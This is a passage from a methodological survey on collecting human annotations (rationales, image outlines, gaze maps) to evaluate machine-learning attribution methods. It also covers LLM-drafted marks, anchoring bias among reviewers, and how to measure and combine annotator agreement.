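As far as they knew, all 65 datasets were in English except one, which was made for machine translation. Datasets in other languages have since appeared, mostly for hate speech. *MFTCXplain* (2025) lists hate-speech datasets with human rationales in Vietnamese, Persian, Brazilian Portuguese and mixtures of English with Tamil or Kannada. *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds word-level rationales in Hindi, Telugu and English, and its authors knew of no earlier hate-speech dataset with such rationales in Hindi or Telugu. BullySent has about 6,400 posts that mix Hindi and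 English. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) uses BullySent and warns that inconsistent spelling and transliteration make its rationales harder to match with a model's.

Hate speech is an understandable priority because a platform that removes a post may have to explain why. But these collections are of little help for testing an attribution method on Hindi film reviews or Vietnamese medical notes. Choice is limited even within the field. For example, *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) uses one English and one Portuguese dataset, partly because few subjective tasks have word-level marks.

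Translating English explanations is one way to obtain them in other languages. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) translates the e-SNLI sentences and their human-written explanations, then marks the parts of each translated sentence that also appear in the translated explanation. It matches surface forms only, so it may miss a word that has a different ending in the explanation. The marked parts also reflect what English readers regarded as evidence. A speaker of Bengali or Arabic might point to something else, such as a verb ending with no counterpart in the English sentence.

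In medicine, privacy further limits who can annotate. Before opening the hospital records that Li and colleagues used, a person must complete training in research with human subjects and accept a data use agreement, so the records cannot be posted on a crowdsourcing site. The agreement also bars researchers from sending the records to outside services such as ChatGPT, which limits the use of language models in place of human annotators.

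### Tables and time series

Nearly everything so far concerns text, which suits human annotation because the features mean something to anyone who can read. Values in a table can be harder to interpret. For example, whether a $400 purchase is evidence of fraud depends on what that customer usually spends and what others spend, and the row may show neither.

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how much researchers may have to simplify the annotation task. The researchers wanted to know whether attribution methods highlighted the features that professional fraud analysts care about. Each online purchase in their data had 112 features, so marking them all for 500 purchases would have required 56,000 judgements per analyst.

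Martin and colleagues instead gave three analysts a spreadsheet with a row for each feature and a column for each "transaction reason", such as a suspicious address. The analysts rated each feature's importance for each reason from 0 (unimportant) to 4 (most important). To evaluate an attribution map, Martin and colleagues averaged the ratings of its six top-scoring features for the reason that applied to the purchase.

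This made the work feasible, but the ratings no longer describe individual purchases. Two purchases flagged for a suspicious address get the same reference ratings, even if one has nothing else odd about it and the other also has an implausible delivery time. An attribution method is supposed to capture that difference. The score also ignores everything outside the top six, so a method is not directly penalized for missing a feature that all three analysts rated 4.

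Legitimate purchases raised another difficulty. The three methods averaged between 2.05 and 2.21 for fraudulent purchases but only 1.22 to 1.28 for legitimate ones. In interviews, the analysts said that when nothing is wrong, all the features seem similarly important. Comments without a personal attack pose a similar problem, but this one affects a much larger share of the data because most purchases are legitimate.

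People may be unable to provide useful annotations for some tabular data. Wiegreffe and Marasović cite recidivism prediction, which often relies on tabular records, as a task that people might struggle to explain even after intensive training. If people cannot reliably predict who will reoffend, their annotations are a poor guide to which columns matter.

Time series are hard to annotate for a related reason. One reading from a heart monitor means almost nothing without its neighbours, so an annotator has to mark a stretch of the recording and decide where it starts and stops. Two cardiologists could identify the same abnormal beat but choose different boundaries. Few people can read such recordings, so the cost is closer to the bottom row of the table above than to the top.

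### Letting a model draft the marks

A language model can mark thousands of texts in the time a person needs for a few, so one compromise is to have a model draft the marks and pay people to check them. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend a similar second round of editing. They allow the first stage to be automatic, but warn that datasets built without the human stage have been of poor quality.

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) used a model to draft rationales for two datasets that had no suitable ones: SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews, and CoLA, which contains sentences that linguists have judged grammatical or ungrammatical. Mihaila first compared several models on hate-speech posts that people had already marked, and chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. After 30 examples from each new dataset had been marked by hand, Mihaila revised the prompt until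 Claude's marks resembled the human ones. Claude then marked about 6,400 sentences from SST-2 and 2,500 from CoLA. Mihaila discarded the sentences whose labels Claude had predicted wrongly and spot-checked the rest.

Mihaila reports agreement between two human annotators on the test sentences as Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like Cohen's kappa. Alpha was 0.84 on SST-2 and 0.64 on CoLA. Mihaila attributes the gap to grammatical faults being harder to spot than words like "excellent".

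The paper gives two accounts of what the two people did, and the meaning of these numbers depends on which is right. According to the main text, they annotated the test sets independently, but according to the appendix, they independently verified marks that the model had drafted, for 195 sentences from SST-2 and 51 from CoLA. If a model marks "acting" and "superb" in the invented review and two people both leave the draft unchanged, they agree perfectly. Yet annotators A, B and C, who started from a blank text, produced three different sets of marks. If the appendix is right, an alpha of 0.84 may partly measure how often both people accepted the same draft.

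Mihaila used the drafted marks to train a small network that predicts which words people would mark. When trained only on the model's marks for SST-2 and CoLA, the network reached an F1 of 0.47 on hate-speech posts that people had marked, compared with 0.40 for the best existing attribution method. This suggests that the drafts capture something of human judgement, but the test is not fully independent because Mihaila had picked the drafting model using data of the same kind. On CoLA, none of the twelve existing methods did better than marking words at random, so that test set is of little use for ranking them.

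Li and colleagues could assess the quality of drafts better, because their annotators did not start from one. They had Google's Gemini 2 Flash mark the evidence for each code in 64 of their discharge summaries. It marked about 27,600 words, while the human annotator had marked 11,400. It found 51% of the annotator's words, but only 21% of the words it marked were ones the annotator had marked. Turning this draft into the annotator's version would require deleting about 340 words per document and adding about 87. Some of the extra words may be real evidence, since the first annotator seems to have missed a lot.

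When Li and colleagues included human marks from five documents in the prompt, the F1 for high blood pressure rose from 0.27 to 0.54. Newer models would probably do better. Li and colleagues also had Gemini mark about 122,000 documents for training, but kept the human marks for evaluation. That seems right, since errors in the test data can change which method ranks first, whereas errors in the training data only lower accuracy somewhat.

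### How drafts influence the people who check them

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested whether it affects people who review a language model's annotations. Their 410 crowd workers assigned themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, to excerpts from community conversations. Some saw no suggestions. Others saw a language model's suggested themes listed under the text, with or without a note that they came from AI. The rest found the suggested answers already highlighted.

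Workers with suggestions were no faster, averaging 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt on the main set of conversations, compared with 54 for workers without them, though they may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They felt more confident, and they adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of themes significantly. They did not fail the comprehension checks more often, so simple inattention does not explain the result. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted answers as the ground truth for evaluating language models, the models scored significantly higher.

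The same thing could happen with highlights. If a model's draft shapes the human annotation, an attribution method scores higher for agreeing with that model. A method trained on such drafts, like Mihaila's, has an advantage over one that was not.

Themes in a conversation are partly a matter of opinion, so workers who accepted a suggestion may have found it reasonable. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with right answers. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. People who had to correct any error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than people who only had to flag errors. A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect, and people who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who liked it.

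This is discouraging for highlights, because correcting a draft can take hundreds of clicks, compared with one to accept it. Beck and colleagues also note that studies often judge machine-drafted annotations by how well the checkers agree, a measure open to the same doubt as Mihaila's alpha of 0.84.

Showing the model's reasoning along with its marks might make matters worse. Palta and colleagues had people rate the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Showing people a language model's argument for a wrong answer raised that answer's average rating by almost half a point, and showing them an argument against the right answer lowered its average rating by more than a point.

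*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what short texts in several languages reveal about their writers, avoids some of this by showing annotators the model's answer only after they have given their own. The model is then useful for finding omissions. In the project's original, routine annotations, the labels people assigned were usually right, but for most categories they had missed many cases, often about half. These figures exaggerate how often people miss something in ordinary work, because the texts were chosen because of disagreements. Still, Li and colleagues' second annotator also exposed omissions, and a model that proposes additional words after a person has finished could reduce them without influencing the first pass. The saving from using a model disappears, however, because someone still has to read every document.

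None of these experiments involved highlighted words, and people may treat a highlight differently from a label or a number. To test this, researchers could have one group highlight 200 film reviews from scratch and another group check draft highlights for the same reviews, with some errors planted in them. At the rate DeYoung and colleagues paid, the 400 annotations would cost only about 280 dollars.

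## Marking images and recording gaze

Text is already divided into words, so annotators only have to choose among them. In a photograph, they must also decide where the evidence for a label such as "husky" starts and stops. Their tools limit how precisely they can mark it, since a rectangle cannot trace an ear and a wide brush cannot pick out a whisker. Researchers have tried several marking tools, and some have instead recorded where people look.

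### Reusing boxes and object masks

The design that takes the least work needs no new annotation. Many image collections come with rectangles or segmentation masks (exact outlines of objects) that people drew to train software to find the objects. Researchers reuse these as human annotations, treating every pixel inside the line as evidence and the rest as irrelevant.

An exact outline of a husky leaves out background that a rectangle would include. But like a rectangle, it gives the tail the same weight as the face, and it also excludes useful context such as a sled. The outline shows only where the dog is, when an explanation should identify what makes it a husky.

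People use context to recognise images, as models do. *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that people can recognise an office from a computer screen alone, and that an image classifier may miss a cow on a beach or report sheep on an empty green hillside. That hillside has no sheep to outline, and a correct attribution map would presumably highlight the grass. Some categories have no defining object to outline. People tell deserts from waterfalls partly by how open or hot the whole scene looks.

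Boxes on medical images can also contain mostly normal tissue or cut off part of the disease. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) uses a collection of more than 18,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities. Faruqui and Dubey merge all the boxes on an X-ray into one mask and train classifiers to concentrate their heat maps inside it. They don't require a heat map to fill the mask, because that would reward the model for highlighting healthy tissue.

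### Pooling outlines from ten people

Researchers can instead ask people to outline the part of an image that matters. Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, gave ten people a tablet and stylus to outline, in 100 photographs, the area most important for recognising the object, or the part they needed to recognise it. These two descriptions may lead to different outlines, because a cat's face may be its most important part, but most people would still recognise a cat with its face covered.

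Mohseni and Ragan combined the ten outlines of each image into a graded map, in which a pixel has more weight if more people included it. Compared with these human maps, LIME's maps had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.58, so more than half of what LIME highlighted lay outside the human annotation, and LIME missed about two fifths of what people had marked.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021) enlarged this collection to 1,100 photographs and 400 texts. There are 50 photographs for each of 20 classes, from aeroplanes to sheep, and five for each of another 20. Ten Mechanical Turk workers annotated each photograph. All had at least 1,000 accepted tasks and an approval rate above 95%. After reading training slides, they used the mouse to lasso the areas that explained the named object. They earned 40 cents for a batch of 12 photographs,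 two of which served as practice and an attention check. At that rate, all the outlines for the 1,100 photographs would have cost about 440 dollars before platform fees.

Mohseni and colleagues then deleted everything outside the object's exact outline to correct for unsteady hands. This also removed any context that people had marked on purpose. If eight of the ten annotators had circled the tracks under a train, the finished map would show nothing there. The graded map therefore improves on an object mask only inside the object, where it shows, for example, that people favour the faces of living things.

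To see whether this makes a difference, Mohseni and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, a gradient method that makes smooth, coarse heat maps from a late layer of a network, to 100 photographs of cats and dogs. They scored each heat map twice, by its average pixel-by-pixel difference from the graded human map and from a binary mask of the animal. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.896, so heat maps that scored well against one reference mostly scored well against the other.

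The scores themselves differed, and Mohseni and colleagues conclude that the graded maps contain additional information. They probably do, but the difference in scores is weak evidence for it. A binary mask gives every pixel of the cat the full value, while a graded map gives many of those pixels a lower value, so the same heat map would get different scores even if the grading were arbitrary.

The comparison with user ratings is more informative. Another 200 workers rated how well the heat maps explained the animal, from 1 to 10. Their ratings correlated at 0.428 with the scores from the graded maps and at 0.268 with the scores from the binary masks. The graded-map scores thus account for about 18% of the variation in ratings, and the mask scores for about 7%.

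The correlation of 0.268 reported for the binary masks may be a misprint. In the study's other two comparisons, the correlation equals the slope of the fitted line (0.896 and 0.428). For the binary masks, the slope is 0.313 and the intercept is 0.268. If the correlation was really 0.313, the graded maps still do better, but by less. The use of cat and dog images may also favour the graded maps, because cats and dogs have faces. For an object without a face, such as a bottle, ten people's outlines might look much like the binary mask.

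The ratings were not a reliable standard either. No participant rated any heat map below 3, although several maps had scored below 0.3 against both references. Those maps highlighted only one animal in photographs that contained more than one. Raters generally gave lower ratings to maps that missed part of the animal than to maps that extended into the background, and to LIME's blocky patches than to Grad-CAM's smooth ones. A low correlation between annotations and ratings may therefore be partly due to the raters.

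### Sharpening a blurred photograph

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) wanted people to show what they needed to see, rather than outline it afterwards. They showed Mechanical Turk workers a blurred photograph and a question about it. Workers sharpened parts of the photograph by rubbing them with the mouse, and the more they rubbed, the sharper a part became. This produced a graded map for each worker and question. On the same photograph of a game, people sharpened the floor when asked about the type of surface, and the player and racket when asked which game was being played.

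Das and colleagues compared three versions of the task by showing the partly sharpened photographs to a second group and measuring how often that group answered correctly.

| What the first group saw | Second group's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blurred photograph and question | 75.2% |
| Blurred photograph, question and answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred photograph, original photograph, question and answer | 71.2% |
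| (Second group saw the original photograph) | 80.0% |

People who weren't shown the answer didn't know when to stop sharpening the image. If asked how many players were visible, they might find two, answer "two" and never sharpen the corner with the third. People who could see the original image did worst, presumably because they had to imagine what someone who couldn't see it would need. Das and colleagues chose the version that showed the answer but not the original, and used it to build VQA-HAT, a dataset of nearly 60,000 maps from about 800 workers.

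Accuracy was 78.7% with the maps and 80.0% with the original photographs, so the maps are close to sufficient. They are not designed to be comprehensive, since the instructions asked people to sharpen as little as possible. Pay per task also encouraged people to finish quickly. Das and colleagues also doubt that a single smallest sufficient region exists. People can still recognize a cat when random pixels of it are blacked out, so many different sets of pixels would be sufficient.

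The maps also include areas that workers sharpened while searching for the answer, such as a sofa sharpened while looking for the dog. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) lists such marks as a source of noise in VQA-HAT. The maps are biased towards the centre as well. A plain blob in the middle of the picture correlated at 0.458 with the human maps, while different people's maps correlated at 0.623 with each other. Das and colleagues suggest that this bias arises partly because the question writers could see the photographs and asked about whatever was in the middle. If so, the centre often does contain the answer, and correcting for centre bias would remove some true evidence.

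### Revealing a picture to a partner

ClickMe, the largest of these collections, grew out of Clicktionary, a two-player game described in *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (2017). One player, the teacher, painted over parts of a photograph with the mouse. The student started with a blank screen and saw only the painted parts appear. Teams did better the less the teacher had to reveal before the student recognised the object.

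Pairing players online was too difficult for more than a few hundred photographs, so in *Learning what and where to attend*, Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018) replaced the student player with a neural network. In their game, ClickMe, a player saw a photograph labelled with its category and painted the parts most informative for recognising that category. The round ended when the network recognised the object or after seven seconds. Faster rounds earned more points, and the best players won gift cards. In less than eight months, 1,235 people produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs.

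Linsley and colleagues found no sign that players had learned to paint whatever helped the network, which would have made the maps a record of what the network relies on. The network recognised the object in about 53.6% of rounds in both the first and the second half of the 200 most active players' games. On ten photographs that appeared in both games, the maps made for a network and those made for a person correlated at 0.59, about the same as maps from separate runs of Clicktionary.

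Two players' maps of the same photograph had an average correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.18 for maps of two different photographs. Some of the agreement therefore comes from players painting similar places regardless of what the photograph shows.

Linsley and colleagues also tested whether the painted parts were enough for recognition. They flashed partly hidden photographs at 120 people, who had about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal. One group saw the parts that ClickMe players had favoured, and reached its best accuracy with only 6% of the pixels visible. The other group saw the parts that attract attention when people view a picture with no task in mind, and needed the whole picture to reach its best accuracy.

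The main bias in ClickMe is towards faces and fronts. Players nearly always painted an animal's face, even a snake's, and for vehicles they favoured engines, cockpits and wheels. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also describes the maps as covering mostly the object and little of its context. The rules probably encourage this, because players have seven seconds to make a partner recognise the object, and few would start with the background.

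*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses ClickMe to measure whether image models rely on the same features as people. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) found that models with higher accuracy agreed less with the ClickMe maps, even when the maps were shrunk to remove fine detail. According to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), the best-matching model captured about half of the variation in the human maps, and agreement fell steeply among more accurate models, which had begun to use features such as background textures.

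### Radiologists' outlines

Only experts can draw the outlines on medical images, and they often disagree about the borders. In CheXlocalize, a collection of chest X-rays, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a pacemaker. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings on the test X-rays. A common measure of agreement is overlap, the area that two outlines share divided by the area that at least one covers. The average overlap between the two groups was highest for enlarged hearts, at 0.72.

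Grad-CAM's overlap with the first group's outlines was on average 24% lower than the second group's. For pacemakers, tubes and other devices, Grad-CAM's overlap was only 0.16, although the classifier detected them very well. Grad-CAM overlapped more than the second group did on two findings that affect the density of lung tissue, probably because radiologists have to judge where such areas end and so draw them differently. The outlines have since become a standard for evaluating newer systems. *MedicalPatchNet*, for example, uses them to compare Grad-CAM with a classifier that scores separate patches of the X-ray and so provides its own explanation.

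In 2026, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reported much better results. On 912 lung scans, Grad-CAM heat maps had an average overlap of 0.72 with the lesions that radiologists had outlined, and the highest-scoring point fell inside the lesion 91% of the time. Three radiologists read the scans first without the heat maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they needed about a quarter less time, but some of the improvement may come from seeing the same scans twice.

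Like an object mask, a radiologist's outline shows where the disease is, but the diagnosis may also depend on other parts of the image. For example, one sign of a collapsed lung is that the normal lung pattern is missing near the edge of the chest. To judge that it is missing, a radiologist needs to know what the rest of the lung looks like, and the outline leaves that out.

*REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* records radiologists' reports and where they looked on chest X-rays, as well as the ellipses they drew around abnormalities. The radiologists agreed closely on anatomy in two trial rounds, with an average overlap of about 0.92 between their boxes around the heart and lungs. But their ellipses around abnormalities barely matched on some X-rays, which they met to discuss between the rounds.

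### What gaze adds and what it confuses

An eye tracker records fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Researchers give longer fixations more weight and blur them into a heat map. Participants only do the task, so they don't have to work out what influenced them, which they may not know, or spend extra time marking it.

Gaze is still an imperfect record of the evidence people use. Müller and colleagues point out that people can often categorise a scene at a glance, before moving their eyes, so they may never look directly at the part they recognised it by. They also look at things irrelevant to the task. Faces attract the eye automatically, and people tend to look at the centre of a picture even when the relevant part is near the edge.

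Gaze also records where people search as well as what they use to decide. Someone looking for a laptop may look at the table first, because laptops are often on tables. The gaze map then highlights the table even if it was empty and contributed nothing to the answer. An image classifier processes the whole picture rather than searching it, so an area can be blank on the attribution map even though the classifier processed it as thoroughly as any other.

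Müller and colleagues tested how much the collection method matters by having people categorise pictures under three conditions. People either just looked at the picture and chose a category, deliberately directed their gaze at the relevant areas, or selected those areas by hand. They then compared the resulting maps with Grad-CAM maps from a classifier. For pictures of single objects, the hand-selected maps were most similar to Grad-CAM's, and natural and deliberate gaze gave similar results. For indoor scenes, the maps from natural gaze were the least similar. For landscapes, all three kinds of map were about equally dissimilar.

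The same attribution map can therefore seem more or less human-like depending on how researchers collected the human data. A simple conversion from gaze to marks would not fix this, because the effect also depends on the kind of image.

Where people look also depends on their task. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, tracked the eyes of 49 students looking at 200 photographs with at least one person in them. One group described each scene, and the other said what someone in the picture was paying attention to. The correlation between the two groups' average gaze maps of the same photograph was 0.658, so the task shifted people's gaze considerably but far from completely.

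Individuals differed much more. The correlation between two people's gaze maps for the same task was only 0.25 to 0.27, compared with 0.58 for ClickMe and 0.62 for VQA-HAT. These numbers are not strictly comparable, because each project smoothed or shrank its maps differently. Still, people probably agree less in where they look than in what they deliberately mark.

Low agreement between people makes it easy for a model to agree with them almost as well as they agree with each other. Christian and colleagues trained four captioning models and compared their attention weights, the weights a model gives to parts of the picture, with the students' gaze. The best model had a correlation of only 0.24 with individual students on one of the tasks, but this was 89% of the agreement between the students. The two models that agreed best with people also had the most diffuse maps, which changed less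 between the tasks than people's did. A model can apparently do well on this test by spreading its attention over the places where people usually look.

### Webcam gaze and marked text

Gaze and marking are easier to compare on text than on images, because software can assign each fixation to a word. *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from ordinary webcams, which are much cheaper than laboratory eye trackers. Participants (126 reading English, 51 Spanish and 19 German) saw a question and then looked for the answer in a short passage. The rationales were the words of the answer, which crowd workers had marked earlier. These answers averaged only two or three words in a passage of 80 to 100, so the test leaves out any other evidence a reader might use.

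Brandl and colleagues first checked whether people looked longer at the answer than at other words. They used a score that is 1 if every word of the answer got more looking time than every other word, and 0.5 if looking time identifies the answer no better than chance. Gaze averaged about 0.6 in English and Spanish and 0.7 in German. One attribution method, which passes the model's output score back through the network layer by layer, scored between 0.67 and 0.96 at identifying the same words.

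Gaze did better for ranking attribution methods. Brandl and colleagues ranked five methods by agreement with gaze and again by agreement with the rationales, for four language models in three languages. In nine of the twelve cases the two rankings were significantly correlated, with coefficients from 0.52 to 0.97. At the lower end of that range, the two rankings could easily put different methods first. Attention weights from a model's first layer tended to rank higher against gaze than against rationales. Brandl and colleagues conclude that webcam gaze can't yet fully replace good rationales, but is useful where researchers can't collect them.

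Some of the weakness comes from reading order, which a better camera would not change. Gaze identified the answer less well the later it came in the passage. Brandl and colleagues suspect that people stop reading once they find the answer. A reader who does this has looked at little else if the answer is in the first line, but at almost the whole passage if it is in the last.

Poor recordings account for some of the rest. On a subset of the English texts, the webcam software's average accuracy during calibration was 24% for the original paid crowd workers, but more than 40% for two groups of unpaid participants. One group was 19 volunteers at their own computers, whose median score for finding the answer was between 0.77 and 0.81. The other was ten people who used the same laptop under the same lighting, but their calibration accuracy still ranged from 11% to 70%. It averaged 54% for the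 six without glasses and 20% for the four with them. Datasets of webcam gaze rarely record whether participants wore glasses, and Brandl and colleagues recommend asking them.

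## What to do when annotators disagree

Annotators A and B of the invented review made the same decision about seven of its eight words. An agreement of 88% sounds high, but both left most words unmarked, so they would have agreed on many words even if they had marked at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Annotator A marked one of the eight words and annotator B marked two. If they had chosen independently, the probability that both marked a given word would be 1/8 × 2/8, and the probability that both left it unmarked would be 7/8 × 6/8. The agreement expected by chance is the sum of these, 0.6875. The observed agreement is 0.875, so kappa is (0.875 − 0.6875) / (1 − 0.6875) = 0.60.

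| Pair | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| A and C | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| B and C | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

B agrees with A on as many words as with C, but kappa is higher for B and C because they marked more words, which makes chance agreement less likely.

Kappa compares two annotators at a time, while Krippendorff's alpha gives one figure for any number of them. Alpha can also be calculated when some annotators skipped some texts, and it can count a small difference between graded marks as less serious than a large one. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. In the review, each word gives three pairs of decisions, and 4 of the 24 pairs differ (two on "acting" and two on "is"), so the observed disagreement is 0.167. Since 6 of the 24 individual decisions are marks, two decisions drawn at random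 would differ 39% of the time, so the expected disagreement is 0.391. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.167/0.391 = 0.57.

Some researchers instead compare each annotator with the majority. This gives higher figures, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. In the review, the majority marked "acting" and "superb", the same words as B. Kappa with the majority is 0.60 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.71 for C, an average of 0.77, while the average between pairs of annotators is 0.57. Even three people who each marked a random fifth of the words would have a kappa of about 0.39 with their own majority, despite a kappa of about 0 with each other.

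### What the published figures compare

DeYoung and colleagues report kappas of 0.62 to 0.85 for six of the seven datasets in ERASER and describe this as substantial agreement or better. However, the kappas come from different kinds of comparison.

| Dataset | Kappa | Comparison | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.85 | Researchers with the existing rationales | 24 |
| e-SNLI | 0.74 | Three annotators with their own majority | 9,807 |
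| MultiRC | 0.73 | Researchers with the existing rationales | 99 |
| Film reviews | 0.71 | Two annotators with their own majority | 96 |
| CoS-E | 0.62 | Researchers with the existing rationales | 100 |
| BoolQ | 0.62 | Three annotators with their own majority | 199 |

The agreement figures for e-SNLI, BoolQ and the film reviews are probably too high, because they compare each annotator with a majority that includes that annotator's own marks. The film reviews had only two annotators, so a word that only one of them marked is a tie. Against the majority, the annotators' marks had a recall of 0.99 but a precision of 0.69. This suggests that ties counted as unmarked, since each annotator's marks would then include nearly all of the majority's.

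The other three comparisons avoid this problem but are small. For FEVER, kappa had a standard deviation of about 0.20 across only 24 documents, so the average could easily be off by 0.08. In most ERASER datasets, the rationales are also whole sentences, so two annotators who pick the same sentence automatically agree on every word in it. Annotators of film reviews mark phrases, so two of them can pick out the same sentence but mark different words.

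For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had three crowd workers label each of 20,148 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The agreement figure most often cited for the dataset is an alpha of 0.46. Mihaila presents this as agreement on rationales, but it almost certainly refers to the labels, because Mathew and colleagues compare it with datasets that have no rationales. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports agreement of 0.42 for the labels and 0.49 for the rationales. In HateBRXplain, where two experts annotated 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, alpha is 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the rationales.

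Agreement can be much lower. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) had at least ten people label each of 122 sentence pairs, explain their choice and highlight the relevant words. Alpha for the highlights averaged 0.22, and was only 0.25 to 0.31 among people who had chosen the same label. Most of the pairs came from earlier work on items that people disagree about, which partly explains the low figures. But Jiang and colleagues cite a study of film reviews by Sullivan and colleagues, where people agreed almost perfectly on the sentiment but alpha for the highlights was only 0.3. Agreement rose when people had to click each word instead of dragging across several.

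### Why annotators disagree

Two annotators may mark different words because one of them made a mistake, because they draw the boundaries of the same evidence differently, or because they have different reasons for the label. Kappa and alpha treat these cases alike. Vague instructions can contribute to any of them.

Some annotators are careless, as Chiang and Lee found when they screened theirs, but it is harder to tell how much of the disagreement in a finished dataset is error. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain posts that some annotators had called hateful and others offensive, but nobody had called normal. They expected people who misread a post to mark different words from everyone else. The average word overlap was 0.59 for pairs of annotators who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label. Some pairs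 marked exactly the same words and still chose different labels. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the annotators mostly read the posts properly but set different thresholds for hate.

This conclusion depends on each person having marked the evidence for their own label. But Mathew and colleagues report that annotators marked words that could justify the final, majority-vote label, and that some of them had not labelled the post themselves. Two people who voted differently may therefore have marked evidence for the same label, and if so, their overlap reveals little about why they disagreed. Muhumuza and colleagues also accept that three annotators per post are too few to separate real differences from noise.

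A more direct way to detect errors is to ask annotators to judge each other's answers. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses VariErr, a dataset of 1,933 explanations for 500 sentence pairs, with four judgements of whether each explanation is valid. The same check would work for highlights. If annotator A accepted C's marks, the difference between their highlights would not be an error.

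Differences in where annotators start and end their highlights are easiest to see when they all work from the same reason. *LITEX* (2025) gave two annotators the sentences, the label and the original annotator's written explanation for 201 e-SNLI examples, and had them highlight the words that supported that explanation. The overlap between their highlights was 0.89, but their overlap with the original highlights was only 0.66 and 0.71.

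B and C differ only on "is" in the invented review, and their overlap is 0.67. So annotators can broadly agree about the evidence and still have overlaps of 0.66 or 0.71, at least in short texts. The 0.89 may also overstate how consistent the task is, because the new annotators worked backwards from a finished explanation, while the original ones highlighted words first and then wrote their own explanations.

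Without a shared explanation, people often have different reasons for the same label. *LITEX* sorts reasons into eight kinds, such as word meaning, missing information and general knowledge about the world. Of 1,002 e-SNLI sentence pairs with three explanations each for the same label, 61% had more than one kind of reason. In one case, two people highlighted the same words, "sweatshirt" and "tank top", to explain a contradiction, but their reasons differed. One thought that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. In another case, people highlighted different words but gave essentially the same explanation.

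*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) shows that a person can give the same label twice for different reasons. The same five people judged each of 225 statements twice, first against a sentence describing a photograph and later against the photograph itself. For 170 statements, the pattern of disagreement changed between the two versions, and Riedler and colleagues compared the 850 pairs of written explanations for these. In 234 pairs, the person gave the same label for a similar reason, and in another 157, the same label for a different reason. A stable label is therefore weak evidence of a stable reason, although these changes need not be random, since the photograph often contained new evidence. Confidence also stayed fairly high when people disagreed, averaging about 4.7 on a six-point scale when the five split three to two, compared with 5.4 when they were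 unanimous.

People also have consistent preferences for certain kinds of reason. Hong and colleagues studied four of the people who had annotated Jiang and colleagues' sentence pairs. One relied on inferences from world knowledge in 54% of explanations, and another in 16%. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise which of four annotators had written an explanation and chosen its label. The classifiers were right 56.5% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% by guessing, and 96.4% of the time from the average of 50. Random carelessness would not make annotators this recognisable, but consistently misunderstanding the task would. Part of the pattern is also writing style, such as the length of the explanations, which would not appear in highlights.

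### Ways to combine the marks

Most comparisons with an attribution map need a single reference annotation, so researchers have to combine the marks somehow. For the review, the usual rules give these results:

| Word | Marked by | All annotators | Majority | Any annotator (union) | Graded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acting | B, C | | marked | marked | 0.67 |
| is | C | | | marked | 0.33 |
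| superb | A, B, C | marked | marked | marked | 1.00 |
| the other five | nobody | | | | 0 |

The rule for combining annotations can determine whether a test distinguishes between two attribution methods. Suppose each method returns as many top-scoring words as the reference contains. If the reference includes only words that all three annotators marked, it contains just "superb", and methods P and Q both score perfectly because they rank that word first. If it includes every word that a majority marked, it contains "superb" and "acting". Q finds both, but P finds only "superb" because it ranks "drags" above "acting".

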